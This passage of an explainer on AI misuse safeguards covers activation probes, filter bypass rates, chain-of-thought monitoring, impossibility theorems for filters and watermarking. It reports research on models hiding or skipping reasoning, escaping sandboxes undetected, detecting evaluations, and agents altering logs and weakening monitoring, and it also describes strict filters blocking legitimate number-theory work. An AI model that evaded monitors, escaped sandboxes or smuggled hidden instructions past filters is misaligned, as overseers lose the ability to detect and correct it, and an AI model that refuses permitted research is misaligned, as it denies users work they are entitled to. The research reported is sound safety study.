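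Probes add almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work on unfinished answers takes care because each training exchange has a single label, even if only its second half is dangerous. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless half a low score. The researchers therefore use softmax to give more weight to positions where the probe's score is high. If the score is −2 in the opening and 3 in the dangerous passage, a position in that passage counts about 148 times as much as one in the opening. During training they also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't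 make a whole exchange look harmful.

In about 7,000 recorded exchanges where testers tried to get information about weapons, 1.4 percent of the attempts succeeded against the best probe. The probe did almost as well as the larger separate classifier, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Combining a probe with a separate classifier is more useful than combining two separate classifiers, because probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to a classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores, 55 percent from the probe and 45 percent from the classifier.

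A company needs access to the model's internal computation to use a probe, so an outside firm that receives only the finished text can't add one. With an open-weight model, anyone can build a probe, but whoever runs the model can leave it out.

### What the text filters cost and stopped

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The table shows how much computing each one needs relative to the older design. A serious bypass is a method that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

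| Design | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious bypasses per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the old filter's computation, not the chatbot's. If the old filter still added 23 percent to the computation needed to run the chatbot, the new one would add less than 1 percent. This reduction removes one of the main reasons for not checking every exchange.

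The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported for the original system, but its later implementation of the old design refused only 0.073 percent of requests. Anthropic measured the new rate over a month in which the filter ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The rate includes correct and mistaken refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, as in the invented example, at least 49 of every 50 refusals would be mistaken, but the real share of harmful requests may be quite different.

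Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts against the final system. They found one serious bypass, which worked for some of the eight questions but not all. This is a good result, but one case is very little evidence for a precise rate. At the old design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses on average. Even at that rate, if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The systems tested also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

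Outside the reward programme, experts using automated tools did find a method that worked across questions against the earlier two-stage version. Government testers have had similar results with other products. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that testers could still bypass every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general bypass had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Good filters therefore seem to stop casual misuse and make determined misuse much slower.

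### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Monitors can also use the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. This text is particularly useful when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out long tasks by running programs, browsing the web and using other tools. A record of an agent's actions may show only that it opened a file, while its reasoning may show that it was looking for a password.

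The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It is now common to use one language model to monitor another by checking its actions, reasoning or both. In the tests in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors with access to the reasoning did far better than those with only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning also made the models easier to monitor.

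A model's written reasoning is informative to a monitor mainly because models need it for difficult tasks. The monitor loses evidence if the model can do the same task without writing anything down, or if it can leave out the revealing parts.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training could make a model's reasoning less informative in several ways. Large amounts of reinforcement learning may make the reasoning less like the human writing on which the model first trained. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, it may stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions. Even rewarding only the final answer may affect the reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five successive conditions for successful monitoring, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm.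 A weak monitor can therefore miss harm even when the reasoning is clear.

### Why reasoning is becoming less informative

In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some were weakening faster than its researchers had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

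In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only managed problems that would take about six, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such a solution would give a monitor no intermediate steps to check.

AISI also told models to leave specified information out of their reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. The recent models in AISI's test were better than earlier ones at leaving the information out, but they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave information out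 in ordinary use.

In a third test, AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor could see only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only as DERWENT, did so in 32 percent.

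The 45 percent figure counts only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test therefore shows that monitoring actions alone has become weaker, but the released product may not escape this often.

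Models may also behave differently when they detect a test or a monitor. In 96 percent of runs of one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after being told about a monitor. This makes it harder to predict from tests how well a monitor will work in use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how model development affects two abilities that should make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models became better at solving problems without written reasoning as they became better at predicting text, and also with some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over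 the reasoning.

Researchers measure text prediction with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average training loss. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 0.44, its loss is 0.82 and its perplexity is about 2.3, as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and reaching it is the basic aim of a language model's first round of training. Progress that makes models more capable thus also seems to make their written reasoning less necessary. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect but expect monitoring through reasoning to become harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and solving problems without written reasoning, though a correlation doesn't prove that one causes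 the other.

OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The post predicts that within a year, reasoning will very probably no longer be usable for monitoring as it is now. AISI is less pessimistic. It still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, 凤凰网 reports. Astra's record also supports continued monitoring, because when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning still revealed it.

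Developers may be able to counteract the trend with additional training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.25 without the reasoning and 0.5 with it, the reasoning supplies one bit of information about the answer. The researchers deliberately made three models' reasoning less informative, and the method then made it more useful to monitors. The method also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe answers from models that the researchers hadn't altered in this way. The training doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly reward the model for getting past one.

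## What can content filters not do?

Better training examples and more computation make a filter more accurate, but they can't supply information that a text doesn't contain. The same letter may be harmless from one sender and criminal from another, and several harmless answers can add up to something harmful. Even a very accurate filter sometimes fails, and people can keep trying to get past it. A mathematical proof also shows that some models would obey harmful prompts that no fast filter could recognise.

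### The same words in different hands

Suppose a model writes an email asking customers to confirm their new address. Either a bank or a fraudster could send it, and a filter that receives only the text must give it the same score in both cases. If one copy in 1,000 is for fraud, the filter can only block all 1,000 or let them all through. Training the filter further can't help, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two uses.

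*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition of a filter, a function that returns a text unchanged if it belongs to a set of permitted texts and otherwise returns a replacement such as "I am unable to answer". The function's output depends only on the text, so it cannot detect harm that depends on the sender.

A company can get around this limit by checking the rest of the conversation, the account's history and any proof of who the user is, as well as the text. Proof of identity helps more than a stated purpose, since anyone can claim to work for a bank. Email providers and banks can also check where a message came from, which the model's owner can't do. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whoever asks for them, so filtering them doesn't depend on the user's intentions.

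### One meaning, countless wordings

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. Suppose a paragraph has ten sentences, each with ten words that could be replaced by either of two synonyms. Each sentence then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, and the paragraph has about 5 × 10⁴⁷. No list could hold them all, so a useful filter has to assess what a text means.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can identify harmful content perfectly. Their first argument concerns computer programs, which language models often write. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it behaves in a certain way, such as harmfully. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. But makers of virus scanners face much the same difficulty in practice, because people who write malicious programs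 try to disguise what the programs do.

The second argument also covers texts of limited length. In this argument, a text is harmful if its reader can recover a harmful meaning from it. If the filter has no information about what the reader can recover, its only consistent policies are to permit everything or to permit nothing.

Neither argument predicts how often a filter fails on the requests people make. A filter built on a language model can recognise many paraphrases it has never processed, because texts with similar meanings tend to produce similar vectors. It can also block text it can't interpret, which most users would rarely notice. The strictest option is to allow only approved outputs. A railway company could have its chatbot choose from 500 checked answers about tickets, so customers would never receive an unexpected one. But the chatbot couldn't write a story about a fox, and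 Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions make a model much less useful.

### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Even a perfect filter for single outputs can't prevent someone from combining permitted outputs into something harmful, as Glukhov and colleagues pointed out in 2023. For example, someone could forge a newspaper front page from a photograph, a headline and a layout. A picture of a flooded street is harmless by itself, and so is an empty front page, which a film crew might need as a prop. A filter that examines each request separately is right to approve both.

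Companies can examine an account's requests together, as OpenAI does when it looks for patterns of biological misuse, but they can't check every combination. An account with 1,000 requests has 499,500 pairs of requests and about 166 million groups of three. A monitor therefore has to work from a summary or look for known warning signs. The user may also get some of the information from another company's model or a library.

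The person also has to know which parts to get and how to combine them. Someone with that knowledge needs the model less, so the model's help adds less danger. Glukhov and colleagues note that the model might also supply the plan, but a request for the plan gives the filter something to detect. They conclude that companies should treat misuse as a problem of computer security, a field that has long relied on access controls and user monitoring because perfect detection is impossible.

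### Small failure rates add up

Models draw their outputs at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt has a probability *p* of getting past the safeguards, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the safeguards fail 1 percent of the time, the chance that they hold 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63 percent.

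| Failure rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If safeguards become ten times as reliable, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That may seriously hinder a person typing each request, but not a program that sends requests automatically.

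Real attempts aren't independent. A prompt filter normally gives the same prompt the same score every time, so repeating a blocked prompt achieves nothing. Suppose the safeguards always stop nine out of ten harmful requests and fail to stop the other one 10 percent of the time. The average failure rate is 1 percent, but a person who picks one of the ten at random and repeats it 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance of success, because nine of them never get through. The formula can also underestimate the chance of success, because people learn from their failures and a method that works for one person can spread to thousands.

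Suspending accounts limits how many times a user can try to get past a filter. If a company suspends an account after five blocked requests, and each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of a success before the suspension is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. With 20 accounts, the chance rises to about 63 percent, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. A company can make this harder by requiring a payment card or proof of identity, but these measures don't apply to a downloaded model, which people can run without an account.

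Getting past a filter once may be enough for someone who wants a single forged photograph. A project that depends on ten different answers is much harder. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts at each answer would yield all ten only about 1 percent of the time.

### A prompt that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit on filters that doesn't depend on luck or missing context. They assumed that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists. Under that assumption, for any program that writes sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a second program, about as fast, and a language model that produces harmful output when given the second program's prompts. No filter that runs much faster than this model can distinguish the harmful prompts from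 the innocent ones.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced them in 1996 as a way to keep a message unreadable until a chosen time. The maker chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* and a starting number *r*. To find the solution, the solver squares *r*, keeps the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeats this *t* times. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so using more processors doesn't help.

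The maker has a shortcut because they know the two primes. The solution is the remainder when *r* raised to the power of 2ᵗ is divided by *n*, and anyone who knows the primes can first replace this huge exponent with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With the primes 7 and 11, *n* is 77 and the divisor is 60. If *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Without the primes, the solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of computation.

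In the theorem, a harmful instruction is locked behind such a puzzle inside a prompt that otherwise looks like an innocent one. Suppose the model has time for a million squarings and the filter has time for 10,000. If the puzzle takes 500,000, the model can solve it and follow the instruction, but the filter can't detect the instruction.

A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that the filter has less, because a company with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model and would then need a way to check the filter. Filters in commercial products use far less computation than the models they protect. Passing suspicious prompts to a stronger filter wouldn't solve the problem, since the first filter wouldn't flag prompts containing the puzzle as suspicious.

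Two further theorems apply even to much slower filters, as long as their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Both theorems require the model to cooperate with the malicious user. In the first, the model and the user share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. In the second, the model and the filter both have a public key, and the proof assumes that secure public-key encryption exists.

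Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct "may exhibit contrived behavior", since it has to look for hidden puzzles in its prompts, solve them and follow the instructions it finds. They argue that weaknesses that at first seemed artificial have later caused real damage. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than 60 million US dollars in an attack on Ethereum, a platform for digital contracts. The comparison is only partly convincing, because that weakness was in contracts that people were already using, while someone would first have to build a model like the one in the proof. The theorem is therefore most relevant to organisations that put their own filter around a model whose maker they don't trust.

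### When the output looks harmless

In the theorem on prompts, the model's answer is openly harmful, so an output filter could still catch it. In a separate theorem on output filters, Ball and colleagues show that for every language model there is a second model, about as fast, and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from those of the first model, even one that runs longer than the model.

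Whether an output is harmful depends on what happens after someone uses it. Neither the model nor the filter can observe those effects, although both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless outputs. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain groups of customers.

The proof relies on hiding the harm behind a puzzle that would take vastly longer to solve than the model takes to run. Nobody could solve it in a reasonable time, so the theorem doesn't cover a recipe that a user can follow or a picture that an analyst can recognise as abuse. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The theorem fits long plans better, where the effects appear only later, and such plans may become more common as companies give models larger tasks.

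Ball and colleagues also considered filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. These fail in a similar way if a hidden watermark can survive the rewriting, because a harmful instruction could survive it too.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

All of these theorems except one special case depend on unproven assumptions about what computers can't do quickly. In October 2026, AI refuted a well-known assumption of this type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT with *n* variables grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of *n*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula.

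Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the exponent in the new algorithm's running time as roughly *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*) for *n* variables. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factors, the exponent equals *n* for 65,536 variables, which is no better than trying every possibility, and is still three quarters of *n* for 2⁶⁴ variables. The algorithm is a theoretical breakthrough, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the methods people already use for such problems. Ball and colleagues don't rely on the refuted hypothesis, and the new algorithm is still far too slow to break their assumptions.

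If P = NP were proved, every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve, at least in theory, and one-way functions and secure public-key encryption would be impossible. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies won't publish their methods. In Computational Complexity's *Cryptography Primer* (2026), Fortnow cites a *New York Times* report that the weakness is in elliptic curves. Fortnow adds that ciphers with a shared secret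 key and secure hash functions are almost surely unaffected. These are the practical counterparts of one-way functions, so the theorem about a shared key seems safe.

The main theorem is more vulnerable because its puzzle depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, a different problem from the one behind elliptic curves. If someone found a fast way to find these factors, a filter could use the puzzle maker's shortcut, and this version of the proof would fail. The public reports don't describe such a method.

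Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from lattices, the mathematics behind two new American encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens lattice cryptography in theory. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, for the sizes in use, the algorithm is far slower than known attacks, which are themselves much too slow to matter. A panel of cryptographers estimated that it would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations.

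None of these results refutes the theorems, but they make it riskier to treat any one cryptographic assumption as permanent. The special case needs no such assumption. If a malicious user and the model share a random secret as long as the message, the user can hide a single harmful prompt from any filter, however powerful.

### Can judgment be separate from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat the filters placed around them. They conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment, so filters can't make an untrusted model safe. This is true if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model, but the proofs don't establish that any existing model defeats such filters, or how often a filter around an ordinary model will fail.

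The theorems also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. A linear probe has that access, because it computes a score from the model's activations. By the time the model follows a hidden instruction, it has already solved the puzzle that concealed it, and the result may be visible in its activations. The probe can then use that result without repeating the model's computation. A malicious developer might train a model to hide the evidence from probes, and the theorems don't determine whether that would work. Probes support the view that outside filters need access to the model, but they don't require the model itself to have good judgment, because someone else can train the probe.

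Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed guarding powerful AI agents with a separate AI that explains the world but has no goals of its own. Ball and colleagues object that the guard would have to be as intelligent as the agent, in which case there would be little reason to use the untrusted agent. This objection assumes that judging a result is about as hard as producing it, but judging is often much easier. For example, a small classifier can recognise a naked body without being able to generate an image of one. The objection is stronger for complicated plans, where predicting the consequences may take as much intelligence as making the plan.

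Building judgment into the model wouldn't guarantee that it refuses harmful requests either, since a refusal is only a probable output and further training can make it less likely. Companies use filters to make misuse slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

### Waiting for better filters, and the cost of strict ones

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause suggests that such filters matter for safety in practice, because Anthropic accepted the commercial cost of delaying some launches rather than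 release the models without better filters. It also suggests that a filter good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor, since a stronger model can do more harm each time the filter fails.

A company that can't improve a filter quickly can make it stricter, but a stricter filter also blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic now prohibits people from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. Computational Complexity quotes the company's warning that the safeguards may also block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity theory. Researchers in these fields could test the assumptions behind the theorems on filters. Fortnow thinks shutting down such research would be counterproductive, because China could probably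 reach the same results within a year.

A filter's average rate of mistaken refusals can be low even when the rate for a small group of users is high. Suppose one user in 1,000 is a number theorist, and the filter wrongly refuses a fifth of number theorists' requests but nobody else's. If everyone makes the same number of requests, the overall rate of mistaken refusals is 0.02 percent, even though the filter makes the product much less useful to number theorists.

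Companies can reduce the damage by giving verified researchers access with looser filters. They then have to decide who counts as a researcher, and users have to reveal more about themselves and their work. A professor at a well-known university can easily prove a legitimate interest in number theory, but a student or an amateur may have no institution to vouch for them.

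## Can generated text and images be recognised afterwards?

Once someone has copied a text or picture out of a chatbot, it may carry no visible sign of where it came from. There are three ways to find out later. The company can embed a watermark during generation or attach provenance metadata to the file. If neither is present, a detector can look for unintended traces of the generation process.

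### Favouring a secret half of the vocabulary

A text watermark uses the random choice of tokens. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a scheme that much later work builds on. Before choosing each token, the program uses the previous token to start a random number generator, which it uses to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. If the calculation also includes a secret key, only someone with the key can repeat it. The program then adds a fixed amount to the score of every green token.

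In the fox story, suppose that "newspaper" and "corner" are green after "The fox folded the". Adding 2 to their scores raises their combined probability from 0.27 to 0.73. The vocabulary is split into different halves after a different word, so the text doesn't favour particular words throughout in a way that a reader could notice.

To check a text, a program with the key reconstructs each division and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the language model. If *g* of the *T* tokens are green, the test is

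*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

Someone writing without the key should choose green tokens about half the time. The lower part of the formula is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance departure from half. For 200 tokens it is about 7.1, so a text with 130 green tokens, 30 more than the expected 100, has a *z* of 30 / 7.1, or 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high only about once in 70,000 times, so such a score is strong evidence of a watermark.

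Suppose someone replaces 60 of the 200 tokens at random. Whether a token is green depends on the token before it, so the signal survives only where both tokens remain, which is in about half the places (0.7 × 0.7). The surplus of 30 green tokens therefore shrinks to about 15. With 115 green tokens, *z* is 2.1, and about one unmarked text in 50 scores that high. A teacher who checked 500 essays that students wrote themselves would find about ten such scores.

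The test also assumes that the tokens are independent. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses "Barack Obama" twenty times contains twenty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that the *z* formula is imprecise and produces more false alarms than it should. It uses an exact calculation instead.

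### Short texts and predictable texts

If 65 percent of a text's tokens are green, *z* is about 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. Greater length can also make up for rewriting. A rewritten text with 57.5 percent green tokens would need about 710 tokens to reach a *z* of 4, the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use.

Predictable text is harder to watermark, whatever its length. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9 percent after "Barack" but is a red word, adding 2 to the scores of the green words lowers its probability only to 99.3 percent. Adding enough to change the word would produce a wrong name.

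In a test with a small language model from Meta, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 percent of watermarked texts of 200 tokens. Nearly all the texts they missed were predictable, and these were typically copies or near copies of human writing that the model had memorised. Missing them is fairly harmless if the aim is to identify machine writing, since a person wrote the words, but it makes the watermark a poor tool for finding memorised text.

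A watermark is also harder to detect when marked text is mixed with unmarked text. If someone pastes the 200-token passage with 130 green tokens into a human document of 1,800 tokens, the surplus is still 30, but the standard deviation rises to 22.4 and *z* falls to 1.3. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches a document for separate marked passages. Its watermark, developed at Meta, remained detectable when the document was ten times as long as the marked text. Because such a search tests many passages, each test needs a stricter threshold to avoid finding a watermark by chance.

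### Watermarks in Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

Adding to the green scores changes how likely the model is to choose each word. Google DeepMind's SynthID for text keeps these probabilities the same on average. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) calls the method tournament sampling. In a small version with three rounds, the program draws eight candidates for the next token from the model's usual probabilities, so the same token can appear several times. The key and the last four tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners go on to the next round with new scores, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

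The tournament needn't distort the text. In a simple case, the program draws two candidates for one round, and each is equally likely to be "paper" or "newspaper". If "paper" scores 1 and "newspaper" scores 0, "paper" wins whenever it is drawn at least once, which is 75 percent of the time. With the scores reversed, it wins 25 percent of the time. Across all possible keys the two cases cancel out, so "paper" keeps its probability of one half. Someone with the key can still check whether the chosen words have unusually high scores. But if the model gives "paper" a probability of 99 percent, both candidates are the same word 98 percent of the time, and the scores then can't affect the choice.

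Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers in a live test of about 20 million Gemini responses. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed between the two groups by no more than 0.02 percent, well within what chance would produce. Google went on to use the watermark in Gemini.

In 2024 OpenAI confirmed that it had a watermark detector for ChatGPT's text but hadn't released it, according to The Decoder (2024). It considered the watermark trivial to bypass, for example by having another model rewrite the text, and worried about the effect on people who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

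European law prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to watermark their models' text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID for text. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain, which marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Developers elsewhere can turn textGrain on for their own products.

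With a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked texts, OpenAI detects 69.0 percent of marked texts in Spanish, the best of the 24 official EU languages, and 42.2 percent in Romanian, the worst. These rates are far below the 98.4 percent from 2023, although the tests aren't directly comparable. Part of the reason may be that current models choose words less randomly. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can narrow the choice further. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for languages with lower detection rates.

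Even a clear result shows only that the model was involved. If Claude translates a novel, it chooses every word of the translation, so the text carries a full watermark even though a person wrote the story. If Claude only corrects the commas, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected, though Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that proofreading can trigger a detection. A university that treats the watermark as proof of cheating could therefore punish a student who wrote their own essay and asked Claude to translate it.

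### Who can check for a text watermark?

Without the watermark key, even a skilled outsider may be unable to tell whether a model marks its text. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried a published test on Claude that asks the model to copy a number and then choose one of four fruits. SynthID's scores depend on the preceding tokens, so a watermark should make the choice of fruit vary with the number.

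The test found no watermark in ten set-ups, although Anthropic states that the model, Claude Fable 5.1, has one. One possible explanation is that SynthID avoids repetitive text by leaving a token unmarked when the few tokens before it have already appeared together earlier. If this check includes the prompt, copying a number from the prompt turns off the watermark exactly where the test looks for it. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on an open-weight model but doesn't know whether Claude works that way.

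A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's choices and none in two older Claude models, which had no watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open-weight model with no watermark also showed a shift of the same size. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began to watermark the older models and one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests.

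Reliable checking therefore depends on the company. OpenAI gives only approved research and academic institutions access to its text detector. In August Anthropic promised a detection service for developers. Companies have reason to be cautious, because someone with unlimited access could keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer found the mark. But restricted access means that a newspaper or a court can't independently verify the company's claims.

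### A pattern in the pixels

SynthID marks an image after it has been generated, whereas the version for text changes the random choices made during generation. One neural network changes the pixel values slightly, and a matching network can later find the pattern. This works with any generator, and a copy or screenshot usually keeps the pattern because it is part of the picture. Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025).

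They tested the version that Google offers to partners on 10,000 pictures, using 30 kinds of everyday change, including compression, noise and colour changes. They set the threshold so that about 0.1 percent of unmarked pictures would be wrongly flagged as marked.

| Changes to the picture | Share of marked pictures detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| All kinds, at random strengths | 99.98% |
| All kinds, at full strength | 99.72% |
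| Several changes combined, at full strength | 98.06% |

The best of the other methods in the comparison detected 90.62 percent at random strengths. Google tested its own product, but its result is still much better than anything available for text, probably because a picture has hundreds of thousands of values in which to hide a signal. At the same threshold, a social network that checked a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about a thousand.

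These tests cover ordinary handling. Deliberate attacks are harder to defend against. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make attacks require substantial resources. Attackers may also want to add a watermark rather than remove one. For example, a politician's supporter might add SynthID's pattern to a genuine but damaging photograph so that people dismiss it as generated. To prevent this, the company could store a numerical fingerprint of every picture it generates and accept a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. But as the number of pictures grows, the company needs more storage and gets more false matches.

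OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026) and to audio in July. It also opened a website where anyone can upload a picture and check it for OpenAI's marks. The public has no equivalent way to check ChatGPT's text.

### The signed history of a file

OpenAI began attaching C2PA metadata to its images in 2024. The metadata records which tool made or changed a file and when. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for real photographs.

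The record is useful because the toolmaker signs it. The software computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, which changes completely if a single pixel changes, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later alters the picture or the record, the check fails.

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the private key vouched for this record, and that nobody has changed the file since. It doesn't prove that the picture is true, because a camera could correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a generated flood. OpenAI's signature doesn't always mean that a picture is invented, because ChatGPT also edits real photographs, and OpenAI warns that the signature doesn't show how much its tools changed.

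A missing record does not show whether a picture was generated. Taking a screenshot, converting the file or uploading it to a platform that strips metadata removes the record. The picture may also predate the scheme or come from a generator that never attached a record. OpenAI's website therefore gives no verdict when it detects neither metadata nor a watermark.

Metadata and watermarks complement each other. Metadata can hold a detailed history but is easy to lose, while a watermark holds little information but survives a screenshot. Neither identifies the user or the prompt.

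### Looking for traces without a mark

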